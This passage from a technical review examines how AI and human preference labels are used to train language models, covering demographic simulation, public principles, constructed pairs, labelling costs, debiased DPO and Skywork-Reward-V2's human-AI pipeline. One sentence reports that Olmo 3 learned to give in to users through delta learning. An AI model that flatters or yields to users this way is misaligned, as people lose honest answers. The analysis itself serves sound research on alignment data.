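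One explanation is that models hardly use the demographic description in a prompt. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing the entire identity changed a model's answers by less than 2% of their distance from real survey results. The change did not reliably bring the answers closer to the new group's views. Descriptions of race had the weakest effect.

The format of the question can matter more. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) had a judge compare answers on behalf of students with different profiles, using four prompts that differed only in the order and labels of the answers. All four prompts favoured the same answer in only 54% to 55% of cases. Averaging the results across prompts removes a constant preference for one position, but not format effects that vary from pair to pair.

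More detailed descriptions of people help somewhat. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each PRISM-X participant, using that person's profile from the original study. The simulated participants ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real ones, but on individual judgements they agreed with people far less than people agreed with their own repeated judgements.

A person's past decisions may predict their preferences better than a profile does. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), He, Qi and colleagues had 32 trained annotators judge pairs from Anthropic's data, with "neutral" allowed as an answer. They then gave language models up to eight of one person's earlier judgements and asked them to predict that person's verdicts on 60 new pairs. This raised accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over the same model without personal examples. The annotators' spoken explanations helped most, while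 records of their clicks and reading often made the predictions worse.

People whose judgements were far from the consensus were harder to predict. This is a serious weakness because majority labels already represent these people worst. Giving judges more context doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four judges had researchers' own papers and six worked examples, but they predicted satisfaction with personalised research reports no better than always guessing the most common response.

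### Principles written by the public

Another remedy is to let the public write the principles that an AI judge applies, as Anthropic tried in 2023 with Collective Constitutional AI. The PRISM survey gives some idea of what such principles can and can't settle, because each participant wrote instructions for an AI model before talking to one.

Common themes were factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness. Participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were far more divided on how important it was for a model to reflect their values (mean 54, standard deviation 26). People could therefore widely agree that a public list of principles should include accuracy, and the judge would still have to choose between the secular and the religious reply.

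People's stated preferences were also only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer. Kirk and colleagues caution that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain part of this. Researchers could use PRISM to run a direct test by having a judge apply each participant's written instructions to the answers that person saw and counting how often it picks their favourite. If it did no better than a judge with no instructions, public principles might make the process fairer without making the labels more representative.

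### Whose idea of an error

In a constructed pair, the label reflects the view of whoever decided what counts as making an answer worse. This is an advantage in the cups example. The photo shows three cups, so changing "three" to "two" makes the answer worse for every user, whatever their religion or country. Asking 1,500 people to vote would cost more and introduce a few mistakes, without adding any information about values. The same is true of a wrong solution to a maths problem, or an answer that ignores a request to write in lowercase, which a program can check.

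When the prompt is "I'm struggling with a loss", the same procedure records the developer's taste as if it were fact. A script could remove the sentence about faith from a religious reply and label the shorter version as worse, or add that sentence to a secular reply and label the longer version as worse. Each rule would produce thousands of consistent labels, but the two sets would contradict each other. If several people judged each pair, their rankings would show any disagreement, such as a 60/40 split, whereas constructed pairs contain no sign that anyone disagrees.

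Delta learning makes the choice even harder to see, because it treats the larger model's answer as better without anyone saying how the answers differ. If the larger model writes secular replies more often, the trained model may learn to do so too, as Olmo 3 learned to give in to users.

Constructed pairs can still be useful if the prompt states the user's preference. When a user writes that their faith is important to them, a reply that ignores this is worse for that user, and a developer who labels it as worse isn't deciding for anyone else.

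### Spending human labels on the people served worst

If an AI judge predicts some people's preferences well and others' badly, a developer can buy human labels mainly from the second group. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, turn this idea into a rule, which they call welfare-aware preference acquisition. (Other methods choose which pairs to send to people in order to raise overall accuracy.)

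The rule measures how well the labels represent person $i$ across $M$ pairs:

$$U_i = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j\ \text{without a human label}} \mathbb{E}\,(\hat p_{ij} - Y_{ij})^2$$

Here $\hat p_{ij}$ is the AI's probability that the person prefers the first answer in pair $j$, and $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. A pair with a human label adds no error. If $\hat p_{ij}$ is 0.9 and the person prefers the second answer, the squared error is 0.81.

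Nobody knows the person's choice before paying for it, so three stronger models estimate it. If their average probability is $\hat\mu_{ij}$, the expected error is

$$s_{ij} = \hat\mu_{ij}(1-\hat p_{ij})^2 + (1-\hat\mu_{ij})\,\hat p_{ij}^2$$

When the AI says 0.9 and the stronger models say 0.4, this comes to 0.49. When they also say 0.9, it is only 0.09, so a human label is less urgent. The next label goes to the pair with the largest estimated gain, which is approximately

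$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\times w_i \times (U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

The weight $w_i$ lets a developer prioritise a chosen group, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The last factor favours people whose preferences the labels currently represent badly, and a lower $\rho$ strengthens this effect. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\rho = -5$, reducing the same error is worth about 2.5 times as much for someone with a $U_i$ of 0.7 as for someone with 0.9. At $\rho = 1$, the factor has no effect.

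With human labels for 20% of the pairs and AI labels for the rest, this method recovered 75% to 86% of the gap in preference prediction accuracy between models trained only on AI labels and models trained only on correct labels. However, the "human" labels in the training experiments were synthetic preferences of invented personas. The team used real survey answers only to test which labels the method selects.

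The method also depends on the stronger models to detect the AI's errors. If they all make the same mistakes as the AI about a group, their predictions will match, and the group will look well represented. This is a real possibility because agreement among AI judges is high. Spending part of the budget on randomly chosen pairs from every group would be a sensible check.

### Testing a stand-in for an absent group

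One test of an AI judge leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining annotators at least as well as the omitted person does. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) applied this test to 288 people's judgements of arguments, and the judge did as well or better 84.1% of the time. But a judge can pass by always following the majority. In the 60/40 example, such a judge would easily outscore anyone in the 40%, even though it never reproduces their views.

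To test whether an AI judge represents a group's preferences, researchers would need pairs of answers on which the group's preferences differ from everyone else's. They would collect labels from members of the group, withhold those labels from the judge, and ask it to predict what share of members prefers each answer. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) similarly treats the judge as an estimator of a group's judgements and compares its estimates with the group's real distribution of labels. Repeating the test without describing the group to the judge would show whether the description improves its predictions.

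The result could be expressed as the number of real people the judge replaces. If 60% of a group prefers A, a random sample of 20 members will typically miss that figure by about 11 percentage points. A judge with a typical error of 11 points is about as informative as 20 members, while one with an error of 25 points is only about as informative as four. Community Alignment's 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators offer a starting point, but ten people spread over several groups are too few to measure any one group's view of a single prompt.

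Researchers would then train one model on the judge's labels and another on the group's own labels, and have other members of the group compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. If these members had no clear preference over enough comparisons, the judge would have been a good substitute for that group on those topics. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several groups, including some that seem very different from the people in the judge's training data. For a group that nobody can recruit, the judge's results with those groups would be the only evidence of how well it can substitute for that group.

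## What labels cost and how to divide a budget

Asking several people from every group about every pair would give the most representative labels, but few developers could afford it. AI labels are cheap enough to cover a whole data set. Developers must therefore decide how many human labels to buy and for which pairs.

### What a label costs

Bansal and colleagues bought both AI and human labels for the same project in 2024. They paid $100 for about 50,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5 Turbo, or a fifth of a cent each, even though they asked for every verdict twice, once with the responses in each order. They paid $720 for 2,000 comparisons by crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two workers judged each comparison, so a comparison cost 36 cents, 180 times the AI price, and a single judgement cost 18 cents, 90 times the AI price.

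Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives higher prices for human labels for 2026. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports something in between for a team of fewer than 20 trained annotators, who spent ten seconds to five minutes on each pair.

| Who labels | Date | Price per pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, asked in both orders | 2024 | $0.002 |
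| Two crowdworkers | 2024 | $0.36 |
| Trained annotators with search engines and AI tools | 2025 | $0.10–0.70 |
| A strong AI model | 2026 | under $0.01 |
| People, Lambert's estimate | 2026 | $1 or more, sometimes over $10 |

The 2025 figure may be low because some of the annotators were authors who worked unpaid. Even at the top of both ranges, 70 cents for five minutes is $8.40 an hour, too little to hire a doctor or a software engineer. Assuming specialists are paid $60 an hour, a two-minute ranking costs $2. Asking three to five of them, as NVIDIA did for its HelpSteer data, costs $6–$10.

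A correction takes longer than a ranking, but it can teach the model more. In the RLHF-V experiment described earlier, 200 corrections worked about as well as 2,200 rankings. On that evidence, a correction could be worth buying at up to 11 times the cost of a ranking, although the comparison was set up in a way that favoured correction.

Constructed pairs cost nothing to label if a script makes the change, or if the developer always prefers the answer from the larger of two models. The developer then pays only for the models to write the answers. Having a model such as GPT-4V insert the errors costs roughly as much as having it judge.

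### What the price per label leaves out

Developers usually buy human labels in bulk. Lambert describes a small contract with a data company as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. At $1 to $10 each, that buys between 50,000 and 500,000 labels. Developers spend most of the first weeks agreeing with the company on what the labels should look like, and they tend to discard more of the early batches. If they discard a third of the labels, each remaining label costs 50% more.

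Timing adds to the cost of human labels. Data companies may need weeks of notice for programming and mathematics, and the developer's training software has to be ready when the labels arrive. If the policy changes in the meantime, the annotators are comparing answers it no longer generates. With an AI judge, the developer can label new answers whenever the policy changes. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on human data that was never used in a finished model.

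These fixed costs keep many small teams from buying any human labels. For a team that can afford both human and AI labels, the better purchase depends on the kind of mistakes each source makes.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose that 70% of people prefer the short answer to a certain kind of request. If a label for the short answer counts as +1 and one for the long answer as −1, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Now let a careless annotator flip each label at random with probability $e$. The average becomes

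$$(1-2e)\times 0.4$$

With $e = 0.2$ the average is 0.24, and with $e = 0.4$ it is 0.08. It stays positive as long as fewer than half of the labels flip, so the short answer still wins, though by less. A smaller average is harder to tell from zero, which is where the extra labels come in. The next table gives the number needed to put the average three standard errors above zero. (The standard error is the typical sampling error of an average.)

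| Labels flipped at random | Average | Labels needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.40 | 48 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 148 |
| 40% | 0.08 | about 1,400 |

Even in the last row, AI labels can be cheaper than human labels. At Bansal's prices, 1,400 AI labels cost $2.80, while 48 perfect human labels cost about $17. If AI judges made only random mistakes, buying human labels would rarely make sense.

A judge biased towards long answers might choose the long answer in half of the cases where a person would choose the short one, and never err in the other direction. If people prefer the short answer 70% of the time, the judge's labels favour it only 35% of the time. Scoring each label +1 for the short answer and −1 for the long one gives an average of −0.3. The 95% margin of error is about 0.19 with 100 labels and about 0.02 with 10,000. The extra labels only make the developer more confident in the false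 conclusion that people prefer long answers.

This judge gets 35% of the labels wrong, fewer than the 40% flipped at random in the last row of the table, but its errors reverse the preference and the random flips do not. A judge's overall rate of agreement with people is a poor guide to how useful its labels are, so the developer also needs to know whether its mistakes are biased in one direction.

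If human labels are mostly noisy and AI labels mostly biased, as suggested earlier, a small number of human labels can show the direction of the AI labels' bias. Buying more human labels does not reduce people's own biases.

### Debiased DPO

Xia and colleagues turn this idea into a training method. An AI judge labels a large set of $N$ pairs, and both the judge and a person label a smaller set of $n$ pairs. The method computes the ordinary DPO loss on the AI labels, then subtracts an estimate of how far those labels distort it:

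$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{AI}} \ell_i(\hat z_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{both}} w_j\big[\,\ell_j(\hat z_j)-\ell_j(z_j)\,\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss for one pair, $\hat z$ is the AI's label and $z$ is the person's. When the two labels agree, the bracketed term is zero. The weight $w$ is 1 if the same model wrote the answers in both sets, and otherwise adjusts for the difference.

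The biased judge above shows how the correction works. Suppose the policy gives the short answer a 62% chance of winning, so that the loss is 0.47 on a pair labelled "short" and 0.97 on one labelled "long". With the judge's labels, the average loss is 0.35 × 0.47 + 0.65 × 0.97, or about 0.80. On the pairs labelled by both, the judge and the person disagree 35% of the time, and each disagreement adds 0.50 to that pair's loss, so the estimated distortion is about 0.18. Subtracting this from 0.80 gives 0.62, which matches the average loss with only human labels (0.7 × 0.47 + 0.3 × 0.97).

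In practice the estimate is noisy because $n$ is small. Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how much less reward the trained policy earns than the best possible one. Up to a constant, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left[\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}+\sqrt{\nu}\;\lVert \hat w-w\rVert\right]$$

where $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, $v$ measures the complexity of the policy, and $\epsilon$ is the lowest value that the proof allows for the reference model's probabilities and the weights. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so the bound is far too loose to predict an actual loss. It is more useful for showing what helps.

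The first term shrinks as the developer buys more AI labels. The second depends on $\nu/n$, so the developer needs a quarter as many human labels with a judge that disagrees with people on 10% of pairs as with one that disagrees on 40%. The developer can therefore spend money on a better judge instead of on annotators. The third term comes from errors in the estimated weights $\hat w$, and more labels may not reduce it. The developer can remove it by having people label pairs from the same model as the AI-labelled pairs.

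Without any AI labels, the second term would be $\sqrt{v/n}$. A simpler calculation suggests that a poor judge does not help. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the share of people who prefer the short answer, and the true share is half. Using only $n$ human labels, the estimate has variance $0.25/n$. If the judge's mistakes go both ways equally, the correction has variance $\nu/n$. Using the judge therefore beats using human labels alone only when the judge disagrees with people on less than a quarter of the pairs, and many of the judges described earlier disagreed more often than that.

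### How well the correction works

In their main experiments, Xia and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of a complete set of true labels to imitate a poor AI judge, then restored the true label on a fifth of the pairs. They compared debiased DPO on this mixture with plain DPO on the same mixture and with DPO on all the true labels. In a further experiment, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, supplied the AI labels, and the larger Qwen3-30B replaced the human annotators. The table gives win rates, which are comparable only within a row because the opponents and graders differ between rows.

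| Task | Source of the true labels | Errors in the AI labels | Mixture | Debiased | All true labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive film reviews | GPT-4o mini | 40% random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | People | 40% random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | People | 40% random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-1.7B's own | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

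The first three rows test random flips, which don't need debiasing because they leave the direction of each preference intact and make it look weaker. With a fifth of the labels restored, about 32% of the mixture is wrong, and a preference that 95% of people share looks like one that 66% share. The target gap between the two scores falls from 2.9 to 0.7, so the policy moves less from its starting point. A smaller $\beta$ would let it move further. The team kept the default settings throughout, so tuning plain DPO for noisy labels might remove some of the advantage of debiasing.

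The last row is the better test because a real judge's mistakes are not random. The two models agreed on 62.4% of the labels, close to the 60% in the other rows. In that row, debiasing closed about 60% of the gap between the mixture and the true labels, compared with 92% on the same dialogue task with random flips. However, the two labellers belong to the same model family and may share biases that people don't have. Qwen3-30B also graded the results.

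Nobody trained a model with plain DPO on only the 20% of pairs that had true labels. That comparison would have shown whether the judge's labels added anything to the true ones. By the calculation above, a judge that disagrees on 40% of pairs may add nothing.

The team also built a debiased version of IPO and a variant that gave the human-labelled pairs extra weight. On summaries, with Qwen3-1.7B now standing in for people, the win rate was 66.2% for the mixture, 71.7% for the debiased version and 77.6% with the extra weight. When the judge is poor, human labels should probably get more weight than the basic correction gives them.

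### Choosing which pairs people label

Debiased DPO works with any representative sample of human labels. Another way to save money is to buy human labels only where they make the most difference.

If the aim is to estimate the judge's bias, the variance calculation shows that the number of human labels for each kind of request should be proportional to the number of pairs of that kind times the square root of their disagreement rate. With equal numbers of summaries and dialogues, and disagreement rates of 10% and 40%, two-thirds of the human labels should go to the dialogues. A pilot of a few hundred pairs labeled by both humans and the judge is enough for a rough estimate of the rates.

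Training results can also guide the choice. In the *RLTHF* figures given earlier, replacing human labels with GPT-4o's lowered results by one percentage point on summaries and 6.5 points on Anthropic's dialogues. A developer who could afford human labels for only one task would have done better to buy them for the dialogues.

Miranda and colleagues (2025) automate the decision with hybrid preference routing, or HyPER. As Ding and colleagues describe it, the method predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on each of several mixtures of human and AI labels, then sends pairs to people or to the AI to match the mixture with the best predicted performance. This accounts for how the value of one human label depends on which others the developer has already bought. Lambert summarises such work as finding that it works best to send a set of difficult pairs to people and most of the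 rest to an AI judge.

Ding and colleagues point out that the HyPER experiments tested reward models and best-of-N sampling but not DPO or reinforcement learning. This gap matters because Melikidze and colleagues found that pairs chosen for their uncertainty produced good reward models but barely improved a policy trained with DPO. The welfare-aware method described in the previous section will generally pick different pairs again, because it doesn't aim to maximise average accuracy.

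### Skywork-Reward-V2

The largest published example of dividing the work comes from Skywork AI, where Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or answers written by language models. The team kept 26 million pairs after checking and used them to train reward models.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs:

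1. Language models describe each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, and what a good answer needs.
2. Annotators label a small "gold" set. They may use search engines and AI models but have to make the final decision themselves.
3. The team trains a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tests it on the gold set.
4. For each gold pair, a search finds similar pairs that nobody has checked. If the reward model ranked the gold pair wrongly, the search returns eight. If it ranked the pair correctly with probability $p$, the search returns $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so four at $p = 0.6$ and one at $p = 0.9$.
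5. Several language models label the new pairs and combine their votes. Their prompt includes similar gold pairs as examples.

One human label therefore tests the reward model, guides the search towards the model's weak spots and serves as an example for the AI judges.

The second stage needs no further human work. The team trained another reward model only on the gold pairs, and kept an existing label if this model and either the best first-stage reward model or the AI judges agreed with it. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and with 92% of their reversals.

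The 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with the new reward model also produced a better Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 40.9 on four tests of its answers, compared with 34.4 when the company's older, larger reward model was used.

### What the human share contributed

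Fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human checking, under 2% of the 26 million. The real share may be closer to 0.4%, because Liu and colleagues report 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over about nine months, which adds up to about 100,000.

To measure how much this small share helped, the team repeated the first stage without people, on an earlier version of the data. The table gives the reward model's average benchmark scores.

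| Treatment of the pairs | After round 1 | After round 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No checking | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| AI judges and a reward model, no people | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| With human labels | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| With human labels, rejected pairs reversed and added | 77.0 | 83.0 |

By the end, human involvement had added about five points. Reversing the rejected pairs added four more with human labels but almost nothing without them (74.5), presumably because the AI's rejections were less reliable. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the reward model over the one trained on the starting set, but 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

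Another experiment suggests that people may not have made the difference on their own. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. With the AI-written descriptions, it rose to 72.1, and with search engines and AI models as well, to 74.2. Differences between the sets could account for up to 0.6 points, so the unaided labels, which added only 0.4, may have contributed nothing. The team paid for human judgement combined with AI help, and a plain crowdworker vote may not be an adequate substitute.

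The method also suits uncontroversial preferences better than contested ones. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide on. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget on accuracy, but it removes many of the pairs on which groups of people differ. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines may leave out minority preferences.

The advantage of human labels may have shrunk since 2025. The team couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models of the time on all the pairs, and says it is an open question whether current models can label well without human guidance.

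### Dividing $50,000

Liu and colleagues express the total cost as

$$B \approx c_H\,|D_{\text{gold}}| + c_1\,|D_{\text{silver}}| + c_2\,|D_{\text{stage 2}}|$$

Each term is a price per pair times a number of pairs. The first covers human labels at $0.50, the second AI labels guided by human examples at $0.05, and the third the automatic checks of the second stage at $0.01. The team assumes these prices.

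Their worked example starts with a budget of $50,000, which would buy 100,000 human labels. They suggest buying only 50,000 and spending the other $25,000 on 500,000 guided AI labels and several million automatic checks. But the guided labels alone would cost $25,000, leaving nothing for the checks. The budget could instead cover 50,000 human labels ($25,000), 200,000 guided labels ($10,000) and 1.5 million automatic checks ($15,000).

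The plan depends heavily on the price of human labels. At $5 per label, which is within Lambert's range, $25,000 buys only 5,000 human labels, far below the roughly 100,000 the team recommends. With so few, the AI judges in step 5 would often have no closely matching gold pair to use as an example, and the reward model trained only on gold pairs would be weak. A developer facing that price might do better to concentrate the human labels on one or two kinds of request where the AI judge is known to perform poorly.

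The team advises stopping when another million checked pairs raises the average benchmark score by less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points. A developer who wants a better policy would be safer applying the same rule to the policy's own results.

### What developers disclose

The companies with the strongest models don't publish how they divide their budgets, and Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Companies often regard human data as an important competitive advantage, which gives them a reason to keep the details private. For example, Anthropic uses constitutional AI for its Claude models, but this doesn't reveal how many human labels it also buys.

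More is known about open models. According to Lambert, NVIDIA combines human preferences bought from the data company Scale AI with AI feedback for its Nemotron models. Ai2 reports that the DPO data for its Olmo 3 7B Instruct model are about half constructed pairs and half pairs ranked by an AI judge. As of 2026, no open model comes with both its complete human preference data and an account of how the developer collected them.

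Preference labels are only part of what companies pay people for. Lambert says human work now goes largely into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do. A company's total spending on human data is therefore weak evidence of who labels its preference pairs.

Lambert recommends that teams starting out try AI feedback first, and expects larger operations to add human data eventually. He bases this on experience in the field and notes that no study has examined the balance between the two across a broad range of tasks.
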